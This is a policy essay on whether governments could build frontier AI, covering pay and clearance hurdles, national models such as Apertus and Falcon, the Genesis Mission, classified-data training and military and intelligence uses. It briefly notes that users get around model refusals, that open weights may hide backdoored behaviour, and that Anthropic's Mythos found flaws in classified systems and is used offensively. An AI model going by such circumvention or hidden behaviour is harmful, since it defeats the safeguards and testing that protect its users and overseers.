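The main federal salary scale stops just below $200,000, and the president earns $400,000. A researcher with a $20 million package gets 50 times the president's salary. Glenn Lockwood, who worked as a contractor in government supercomputing before moving to the AI industry, thinks this gap makes direct hiring hopeless. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, his 2024 response to a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, he ridicules the idea of "affordable mission-driven staff" in AI. He argues that to compete, a government would have to pay its researchers more than the president, offer them a clear mission and build a culture that supports its best performers. He thinks such a culture would be especially difficult to build in agencies that decide by consensus and rarely dismiss anyone.

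Congress could change the pay rules, and a project with an Apollo-sized budget could afford higher salaries. A thousand researchers at $20 million each would cost $20 billion, or 8% of one year's budget. Leicht's plan for a coalition of middle powers budgets about $65 billion for staff over four years. Paying public employees that much would be politically awkward, but cheap compared with buying chips and using them badly.

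Citizenship is a harder obstacle, since generally only American citizens can hold a security clearance. The labs employ many people on visas, and jhallard thinks threatening their right to work could do more damage than seizing chips. A project could let foreign researchers work on the unclassified parts of a frontier model, but it would have to decide which parts those are. It could also offer them citizenship quickly, though the security checks would still take time.

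Clearing a company can also take a long time. The Pentagon needed 18 months to approve Anthropic for top secret work, even though the company was willing and its product was already popular with officials. In that time, an isolated project that developed no new methods would lose a fivefold advantage in computing power. Anthropic kept improving its public models during the checks. A state-run project could do the same if it started in the open and moved to classified sites later, but one that insisted on full secrecy from the first day would have to wait for clearance.

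The Covid programmes showed that procurement can be quick when officials want it to be, but ordinary disputes can easily take months. The Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged drafts over two restrictions for three months, about three quarters of the time xAI took to build its first Colossus data centre. Priority orders would help a government get equipment, but they wouldn't settle a dispute about what a model may be used for.

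Lockwood also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget and the government shuts down. He was lucky during one shutdown because his employer, a contractor, kept paying him. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. At the rent Anthropic was paying xAI for one group of chips, leaving them idle for that long would waste about $1.8 billion. Congress could prevent this by funding the data centre several years in advance, which chip and power suppliers would also want.

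### The form that loses least speed

These problems are worst for a new government laboratory staffed by civil servants, which is the arrangement Lockwood attacks. He thinks it makes no sense for the government to build its own version of what private labs already do, and doubts that existing public supercomputers could finish training a model with a trillion weights. Those supercomputers were built for other work, so his doubt is weak evidence against a new machine, but the hiring problem would remain.

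The Manhattan Project suggests a way round it. The army directed the work and controlled security, but contractors ran most of the sites. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. American national laboratories still work this way. For example, the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge. Lockwood himself praises this arrangement. A state-run project could therefore let researchers stay employed by their companies, with company pay and managers they already trust, while the government chose the goal and supplied the chips.

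The comparison is limited because AI researchers have other offers. In the 1940s no company was building atomic bombs to sell, so physicists who refused to join could not earn millions doing the same work elsewhere. Lockwood argues more generally that the government led in nuclear weapons and the moon landings because private companies saw no profit in them. Wartime loyalty also brought scientists to Los Alamos. No comparable motive exists now, though a serious attack or a sudden Chinese lead in AI might create one.

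A voluntary joint venture between the labs and the cloud companies would probably slow development the least. The government would place priority orders for the venture's equipment, compensate shareholders and keep most of the existing teams together under their own managers. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main military AI programme, is a smaller example of this approach. According to Il Foglio, the state paid and supervised from a distance while companies did the development. A hostile takeover would secure the chips just as quickly but drive away some of the people who know how to use them. A civil service laboratory would start without the chips or the people, and would have to compete for staff with the companies it was trying to overtake.

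The drawback of a joint venture is that companies keep some power to refuse government requests. Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon because it employed the researchers and would train the next model. A government could reduce this risk by agreeing on permitted uses before it committed the money, and by owning the data centres and weights. Then a company that left the project would take its staff but not the machines or the current model. If several companies' researchers worked at the same site, the remaining researchers might carry on without that company. The project would still lose time, but less than if the government had to start again.

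## What government-built models have achieved so far

Where a fair comparison is possible, government-built models have trailed the best private model of the time by six months to two years. But their builders had small budgets, and most cared more about language coverage, independence from foreign suppliers or reproducible science than about building the strongest model. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what a government with a great power's resources could do.

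### The models

The compute figures in this table assume six operations per weight per token. K-EXAONE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the calculation includes only those weights. The Apertus figure comes from its developers.

| Model | Builder | Date | Weights | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Published | Distance from the best private model |
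|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | 4.9 terabytes of text and images | Unknown | Some smaller models and code | Unknown |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Weights | 6–10 months |
| TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom | September 2024 | 115 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | Weights | At least 10 months, judging by its successor |
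| Falcon-H1 34B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Weights | Unclear; compared mainly with other open models |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data and code | About 2 years |
| K-EXAONE | LG, for South Korea's national programme | January 2026 | 236 billion, 23 billion in use | 11 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Weights | Unclear; roughly level with open models about 5 months older |

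The Beijing Academy is a non-profit laboratory backed by the city government and China's science ministry. It announced Wu Dao 2.0 a year after GPT-3, with ten times as many weights. This overstated its lead, because Wu Dao was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while GPT-3 used all of them. The project's most lasting effect was probably on the people who worked on it. Tang Jie, who led the project, also co-founded the company now called Z.ai, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to it, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

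Abu Dhabi's institute came closest to the frontier. Its Falcon 180B generally scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten and six months earlier, and GPT-4 had taken less than six times as much compute. The institute then stopped scaling up. Falcon-H1 took almost exactly as much compute as Falcon 180B, based on the size and training data listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, the largest known private run grew about 19-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok 3, which widened the compute gap from less than six times to more than 100 times.

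China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained TeleChat2 and a second model with a trillion weights entirely on Chinese chips. In a July 2025 technical report, the company said the next version outperformed GPT-4o and o1-mini, which were then 14 and 10 months old. OpenAI had already replaced both with stronger models. China Telecom had a limited supply of Chinese chips, so this result reflects the country's hardware as well as the company's skill.

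South Korea runs its programme as a knockout competition. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five company-led teams, offered them chips and data, and asked them to reach 95% of the best foreign models' performance. It planned to drop the weakest team every six months. This is a contractor project, because the companies own the models but the ministry sets the goal and judges the results. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company, because its model used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen and the rules required teams to train everything themselves. LG's K-EXAONE did best in that round, and in LG's own tests it scored slightly above two open models from the summer of 2025.

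Naver's elimination shows how requiring a model to be built independently can make it less capable. A government that wanted the strongest model as soon as possible would have let Naver use the borrowed part.

### What the builders wanted

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveyed national programmes across more than 18 regions. Governments mostly wanted to depend less on foreign technology, keep citizens' data within the country and serve languages that global companies neglect. Budgets varied widely. Brazil set aside $200 million for a national language model as part of a $4.2 billion AI plan.

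Small national models can do well on local tasks. In December 2024, researchers tested the Bulgarian model BgGPT on exams from the country's education ministry. In some cases it beat better-known models, including ChatGPT. In Sweden, a hospital group has tested the national model GPT-SW3 on summarising medical records, and the group's strategic director values having complete control over the model.

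Apertus, built by two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, had the most ambitious version of these aims. Its developers trained it on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*). They used only openly available data and removed the pages of any website that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even from older collections. They also changed the training method to keep the model from memorising long passages, and it resisted memorisation even after training on the same text 128 times.

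Anyone can inspect the weights, the data and the code, which no leading private lab allows. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, extend this to "open values", meaning a published charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour. Most of the government-built models in the table are also open in some way. On secrecy, then, the public record runs opposite to what one might expect of a state: governments have been more open than the leading private labs. (A secret model would not appear in the table, of course.)

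Apertus has had mixed results in use. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it had passed four million downloads a year after its launch. Swissinfo's German version, *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* ("The Swiss AI model Apertus after one year"), gives more telling figures from the head of the Apertus community, who knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, a task that suits it because it is good at Swiss languages and can run without sending data abroad. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried it in a search tool for citizens' questions but hasn't used it for clients because its answers stray too far from their sources.

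Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. The team continued training the 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens, adding images and sound, and gave it an optional step-by-step reasoning mode. By the usual rule, this took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth of the original run. Scores rose on nearly every benchmark, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models whose developers publish only the weights.

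### How much of the gap money explains

The main Apertus training run took about 6 million chip-hours. Lu and colleagues' figures for another open model, Olmo 3.1, imply a price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the Apertus run would have cost about $12 million. In 2024, OpenAI spent around 40 times as much on the final training runs of its released models. Swissinfo's *Intelligenza artificiale in Svizzera* ("Artificial intelligence in Switzerland") puts federal funding for the whole Swiss AI Initiative at 20 million francs up to 2028.

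Grok 3, which xAI released seven months before Apertus, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratio is

4 × 10²⁶ / 6.74 × 10²⁴ ≈ 59.

If compute and methods together improve 13.5-fold a year, as they did before the recent speed-up, a 59-fold disadvantage in compute puts a model 1.6 years behind (ln 59 / ln 13.5). An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the model was around two years behind the best American ones at its launch. On these figures, lack of compute explains about four fifths of the gap.

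That is probably too generous, because Grok 3 was an unusually large training run. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have had 15 times the compute of Apertus, which would explain about one year of the gap, or only half of it. Both answers are rough, since the two-year estimate of the gap is one engineer's opinion.

DeepSeek V3 weakens the explanation that Apertus trailed other models because of its small budget. The private Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, nine months before Apertus. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as Apertus. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, while Apertus trailed even open-weight models of its own size, especially in programming, mathematics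 and logic.

Part of the difference comes from design, because Apertus uses all 70 billion weights for every token, whereas a mixture of experts can store more knowledge for the same compute. The data rules also contribute. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built one of its own models on Apertus, told Swissinfo that a truly open developer probably can't use certain data and that this affects the model's abilities.

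Experience is the remaining difference, and the Apertus report is unusually frank about it. Training the model was the largest job CSCS had ever run on Alps, its supercomputer. The engineers had to deal with slow storage, a graphics driver fault that made performance unpredictable and a Linux kernel bug that crashed machines. After they fixed these problems, training ran at a good speed, with 4,096 chips each processing 723 tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues think about 90 days is realistic even now that the system works, because of failures and other delays. Private labs have delays too, but they have already solved many of these problems on earlier runs.

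None of these disadvantages applies to every state. Switzerland chose its data rules, other governments can copy a better design, and engineers learn by doing, although government pay makes the best ones hard to hire. Lu and colleagues call the disadvantage of starting late "capability debt". A country that puts off building models may later find chips cheaper but have no one who knows how to use them.

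Lack of money is a less likely explanation for Abu Dhabi, whose government could easily have paid for larger training runs. Its state-backed investor MGX bought shares in private labs, including OpenAI and xAI, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge data centre campus with American companies. The rulers seem to have decided that they would gain more from owning part of the leading labs than from competing with them. A government rich enough to build a frontier model can usually buy a stake in a lab that makes one, so it may have less incentive to build its own.

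Small budgets are therefore the main reason government models are so far behind the frontier. Apertus did worse than DeepSeek V3 mainly because of inexperience and self-imposed rules. How well a state would do if it spent as much as a leading lab remains untested. No model in the table whose compute is known used even a fiftieth as much as Grok 3.

Switzerland can't run the test with its present machine, Alps. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version, due in 2027, will be the largest model the developers can train on their own infrastructure. Alps has 10,752 chips of the kind used to train Apertus. If all of them ran for 90 days at the same efficiency as in that training, they would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than it took to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. In Blick's *Schweiz lanciert neue Apertus-Version im Frühling* ("Switzerland launches new Apertus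 version in the spring"), the director of CSCS warns that Alps is already reaching its limits and proposes working with other countries.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's earlier "fifth generation" computer project had more money and failed for a different reason. The country's trade and industry ministry began the ten-year programme in 1982 to build computers that would reason, translate and hold conversations. It set up a central institute with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. The project cost more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time.

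The institute chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. It designed special parallel machines to do this quickly. The machines worked, but few people had a use for them. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that they soon ran the same programs at a fraction of the price, and writing enough rules for a computer to understand language proved unworkable. By 1992, the project had trained many researchers and published its software, but Japan had no lead in AI.

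Foreign governments took the threat seriously. The United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response, and Britain funded the Alvey programme. So a state project can prompt other governments to compete even if its technical approach fails.

The ministry's mistake was to choose its method at the start and follow it for a decade. A government building a language model today is safer while it is behind, because it can copy methods that others have shown to work, as Lu and colleagues recommend. The danger returns if the project catches up and has no one left to copy. It then needs people with the authority to abandon an approach after the government has announced it.

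### The Genesis Mission

The American government's largest public effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge and required it to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and experimental equipment in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform would include AI agents and models for particular sciences. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one.

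The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). That is very different from building the most capable general model. A private lab's model could make scientists much more productive if it were connected to the right instruments and data, and companies have contributed access to their models for this purpose.

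The money is also on a different scale from the Manhattan Project's. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* gives these figures:

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress refused |
| Senate draft for Genesis work in three offices | up to about $468 million | Not yet law |
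| About 15 federal agencies | more than $5 billion | Committed |
| Companies | $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help | Committed |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing matched the whole Senate figure every four or five days. The agencies and companies have together committed about $7.5 billion, less than Anthropic spent on computing that quarter, and only some of those commitments will go to training models. Congress has until midnight on 11 December to agree on a budget or extend the current one. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting it. According to Zhang, he has also had to answer reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

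Hardware may soon be less of a constraint. In October 2025, the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That would be over three times the compute used to train Grok 3 and about 200 times that used to train Apertus. But the department would have to give the whole machine to one model, and scientists in many fields want to use it.

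#### Genesis-Science-1

The mission's first large language model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department is developing with Arcee, a small American company that trains open-weight models. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes how they divide the work. The national laboratories choose the problems, supply data and practice environments, and judge the results. Arcee will train the model and build the software around it. Unlike the Manhattan Project's contractors, it is also supplying the machines, and it has already secured the computing power.

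Arcee describes Genesis-Science-1 as "trillion-parameter-class", or roughly a trillion weights. The model will build on the next generation of Arcee's Trinity models, and in July Arcee planned to publish it before the end of the year. The largest current Trinity model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and put the cost of the whole effort at $20 million. Unless the new training run is far larger, Genesis-Science-1 will probably be well behind the best private models in general ability.

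Genesis-Science-1's advantage would have to come from the Department of Energy's laboratories. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes training in "workbenches" that copy real research situations. The model might get an old Fortran program, an unfinished set of simulations and several conflicting logs. It must then plan the work, run approved tools in a sealed environment, change its approach when the evidence changes, and write a report that another scientist can check. Experts decide whether the conclusion is sound. The first subjects include modernising supercomputer code, materials science and energy systems.

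This could be an advantage for a state, because the national laboratories employ thousands of people who know their subjects well enough to design good practice environments. The laboratories also have records of failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish and which Arcee considers some of the most useful training material. But turning old records into training data is slow. Gil told FedScoop that his teams had prepared hundreds of datasets and still had a huge amount of work ahead.

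The Department of Energy wants open weights because a laboratory may need to keep the same version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it without depending on a company's servers. On 7 August 2026, it invited companies and universities to offer models, data and specialised versions (Department of Energy, 2026). The first deadline for pretraining data was a week later, with further rounds every three months.

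This arrangement is quick and cheap for the government, but it leaves much of the practical knowledge with Arcee. Sitaraman and Parek warn that outsourcing can leave officials knowing too little about the technology to manage their contractors well. The laboratories will at least learn how to test a model and design its tasks. If the department later wanted to train a frontier model itself, it would still need people with experience of large training runs.

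### Building, buying and adapting

For most governments, the practical alternative to building a model is to buy access to one or adapt an open one. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus or Singapore's SEA-LION models, compare these options for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery. The main ones are:

- paying a company for each request, which takes almost no preparation but sends data to the company
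- renting a private copy, which can keep the data inside a government-approved cloud
- adapting an open-weight model, which gives the government lasting control over its own copy
- training from scratch, which gives the most control and costs by far the most.

Governments can also combine public and private efforts. France and Germany, for example, are working with the European companies Mistral and SAP on a system for their public administrations that will run in European data centres.

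Singapore decided in late 2022 to train its own SEA-LION models, mainly to gain the skills. The first ones were small, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and were trained from scratch. The best open model at the time, Meta's first LLaMA, was not licensed for commercial use. Open models with better licences soon appeared, while frontier models grew beyond what a government team could match with the text it could legally use. From the second version on, Singapore took other developers' models and continued training them on Southeast Asian languages. For the 70-billion-weight version, this took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one eightieth of the main Apertus run. The fourth version was smaller because users in the region couldn't afford to run large models.

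Training a model from scratch also costs more than the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. They add that good training software can double a team's efficiency and that a government can't buy it ready-made. They suggest budgeting roughly by the market value of companies that have already built models of the desired quality. For frontier models, those companies are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This overstates the cost, since a company's value includes its customers and future profits, but it is a better warning than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3.

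A government also has to persuade people to use what it builds. Three companies had 88% of the market for business access to language models in 2025. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions and then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues think public models have a better chance where companies see little profit or where users need a local institution they trust.

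The strongest argument against buying access to a model is that the supplier, or the supplier's government, can end the service. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, said at a conference in Zurich that access to foreign AI was not guaranteed. Blick cites the American order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's best models, as the prominent example. The argument is sound, but a government can also avoid this risk by downloading an open-weight model, which nobody can then switch off. Building a model from scratch makes sense if a country needs to know exactly what data went into it, wants to train its own experts, or fears that companies will stop publishing weights.

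These comparisons are about public services, where a model somewhat behind the frontier is often good enough. They matter less to a government that wants to be ahead of every private lab. It could buy or download an existing model to build on, but that alone would not put it ahead of the company that made the model.

### What any government can download

Any state, however small its budget, can at least download the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, that was Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. At 13.5-fold progress a year, three months corresponds to a factor of about two in effective compute, and the two years between Apertus and the frontier to a factor of about 180.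 A government that downloaded Kimi would therefore start far closer to the frontier than Switzerland got by training its own model.

It would still need chips to run the model, and many of them if a whole administration used a model this size. The three-month figure is also an average over benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters a lot to intelligence agencies.

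An American or European agency may not trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, even on its own machines, because the weights can contain hidden behaviour that testing misses. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's calculation, so a government that avoids Chinese models falls roughly three months further behind. The Genesis Mission's open models could narrow this gap if they are good enough.

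Private labs' unreleased models are even further ahead. Anthropic's internal lead of almost seven points on its capability index equals about six months of progress at the earlier rate. A government using Kimi would therefore be perhaps nine months behind the strongest private model. It could narrow the gap by training Kimi further on its own data, but it would be improving a copy of an existing model while Moonshot and the American labs worked on their next ones.

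The minimum also depends on companies continuing to give their best models away. Chinese labs do this partly to win users abroad, and they could stop if Beijing decided that the models were too useful to foreign armies. A government could keep using the last release it had downloaded, but it would fall another month behind the frontier with each month that passed unless it could develop the model further itself.

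## Secret data, and intelligence and military uses

A government could get more out of the same model than others can. Its agencies hold intercepted communications, intelligence reports, weapons test records, and tax and health files that no private lab may use. They can also allow uses that companies forbid, and connect a model to their own sensors, databases and weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies already do some of this with models they buy, which gives some idea of how useful each advantage is. Most of the evidence comes from officials and the press, because the agencies publish few results.

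### Three ways to give a model secret data

A government can include its files in pretraining, alongside text from the internet. The model then learns a little from each token, and afterwards nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular document. Fine-tuning is cheaper. The government takes a finished model and trains it for a little longer on a selected set of its own files. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, point out that this needs far less equipment than pretraining. (Goldman is a strategist at the NSA.)

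A model can also read secret files at run time without any training, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq and asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf:

- Beforehand, software splits the classified reports into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
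- The software turns her question into numbers too, then looks for the closest passages in the library she has clearance to use.
- The model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer from them.
- At the end of the session, the system usually deletes the questions and answers.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reading at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the weights | Creates them | Adjusts them, or adds a small extra set | None |
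| Cost | A full training run | A small fraction of one | Only the cost of searching and answering |
| New documents | Need more training | Need more training | Available as soon as the software has indexed them |
| Who can get at a secret | Potentially every user | Potentially every user | Only people cleared for that document |

A model trained on secret data could learn an agency's jargon or how to interpret readings from an unusual sensor, and it might connect facts from thousands of documents that a search would never bring up together.

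### The Pentagon's training plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time, models could read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would happen in data centres approved for secret work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials first wanted to see how well the models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

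Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the public would never have access to the versions trained on secret data. But Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that such a model could leak secrets inside the department. If the whole department shared one model, people could get information from it that they had no clearance to see.

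Intelligence agencies prevent this among their staff through compartmentalisation, letting each worker know only what their task requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that a model trained on everything would end compartmentalisation. An analyst who covers Iraq could ask the model for the real names of an agency's sources in an Asian country. The argument is sound, though Raymond benefits from it because his company prepares files for retrieval systems. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem a Catch-22, because giving a model enough information to be useful also means giving it too much.

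A developer could train the model to refuse such questions, though users often find ways around refusals. Training methods like the one used for Apertus can stop a model from reciting long passages, but they may not protect something as short as a source's name. A government could also fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each compartment and load only those a user has clearance for. This would keep the secrets apart but lose the connections between compartments that make training on all the data attractive.

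Retrieval looks like the better choice for most purposes, as long as each document is labelled correctly. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. In a memo, the department blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered its mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

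### How much secret text there is

Most government archives are tiny compared with pretraining datasets. The 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained in 2010 contain about 261 million words, or roughly 350 million tokens. Apertus trained on more than 40,000 times as much text.

Health records are a larger source, but still small compared with the training data of a language model. Researchers in London trained a model called Foresight on the records of 57 million people in England, which covered about 10 billion events such as diagnoses and hospital admissions. Even at ten tokens per event, this is less than 1% of Apertus' training data. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that nobody had consulted them. The state needed doctors and patients to accept this use of the records even though it already held them.

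Intercepted communications are the exception. In 2013, the NSA estimated that it touched 1.6% of the world's internet traffic, about 29 petabytes a day, and selected 0.025% of this, or 7.3 terabytes a day, for review. If that were all text, at four bytes per token, it would be 1.8 trillion tokens a day, enough to match Apertus' whole training set in just over eight days. But much internet traffic is video, and private chatter probably teaches a model little about mathematics or programming. Goldman and Grossman consider the lack of good data a fundamental limitation in specialised fields such as warfare, even though Goldman's agency collects so much data.

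### Private data against general scale

Bloomberg, the financial information company, has already tried to build a better model from private data. Its model, BloombergGPT (Wu et al., 2023), had 50 billion weights. About half of its training data, 363 billion tokens, came from financial documents that the company had collected over four decades. The model did better on financial tasks than open general models of similar size. However, two weeks before the paper appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which used roughly 100 times as much training compute.

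Li and colleagues compared the two later that year in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether financial news is good or bad | 51 | 86 |
| Answering a series of questions about a company's accounts | 43 | 76 |
| Picking out names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

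GPT-4 easily beat BloombergGPT on the tasks that needed understanding or arithmetic, but BloombergGPT kept a small lead on a narrow one. Results in medicine were similar. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5% on a test based on American licensing exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with careful prompting alone.

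So a government that trained a weaker model from scratch on its own files would probably do worse than one that bought the best general model. At the 13.5-fold yearly progress estimated earlier, a 100-fold difference in compute equals about 21 months of progress. But nobody fine-tuned GPT-4 on Bloomberg's archive, and the result might have been better than either GPT-4 or BloombergGPT. A state-run project that had a frontier model could fine-tune it on its own data.

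These tests also measured skills that a model can learn from public text. A model can't work out the name of a spy or the result of an unpublished experiment, however large it is. A government's own files contain such facts, and retrieval can supply them without training. Fine-tuning makes more sense for weapons test records, because engineers want the model to learn how designs behave in general as well as look up individual results.

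### Sorting intercepts and choosing targets

An agency that intercepts more than its analysts can read could use a language model to read more of it. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so one H100 at 40% of its maximum speed, running a model that uses 100 billion weights, could read about 170 million tokens a day. About 11,000 H100s could read everything the NSA selected for review each day in 2013, even if it were all text. Reading the full 29 petabytes of daily traffic could take more than 40 million H100s, which is more than the United States probably has. The NSA would still need methods that take less computation to discard most of the traffic first.

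The NSA greatly sped up its delivery of intelligence before language models existed. In 2007 it set up the Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq to help protect troops from roadside bombs. The system combined intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. According to Goldman and Grossman, it cut the time to get information to troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

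The Pentagon's Maven programme has done something similar for targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), CSET reported that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that gain came from putting images, maps and sensor data into one system. Maven now uses language models too. It has helped American forces analyse intelligence and suggested targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

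The language model inside Maven seems fairly easy to replace. After the Pentagon banned Anthropic, it moved all of Maven from Claude to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had defended the ban, so he had a reason to praise the replacements. Users' preferences are also weak evidence of whether the suggested targets were correct. Error rates would be much better evidence, but he gave none.

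### Finding flaws in software and codes

A better general model makes the clearest difference in hacking and cryptography. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at attacking computers to release to the public. It limited access to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them. The NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, according to an Axios report summarised in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Kanchwala, 2026).

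Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software as part of Project Glasswing. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic extended access to around 150 more organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

The American government also allowed tests of Mythos on its own networks. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...". An unnamed official quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) was more cautious, saying that Mythos had found certain weaknesses within hours but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Even on the official's account, a private company's model quickly found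 weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems.

The NSA wanted to use Mythos against foreign networks as well. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help it adapt the model, though it was unclear whether they took part in live operations. In August, officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos "experimentally" to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and to test the American military's defences.

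This access was unreliable. Technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear instructions on how to get or use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A state-run project would free the NSA from depending on Anthropic, but politicians could still restrict who used the model.

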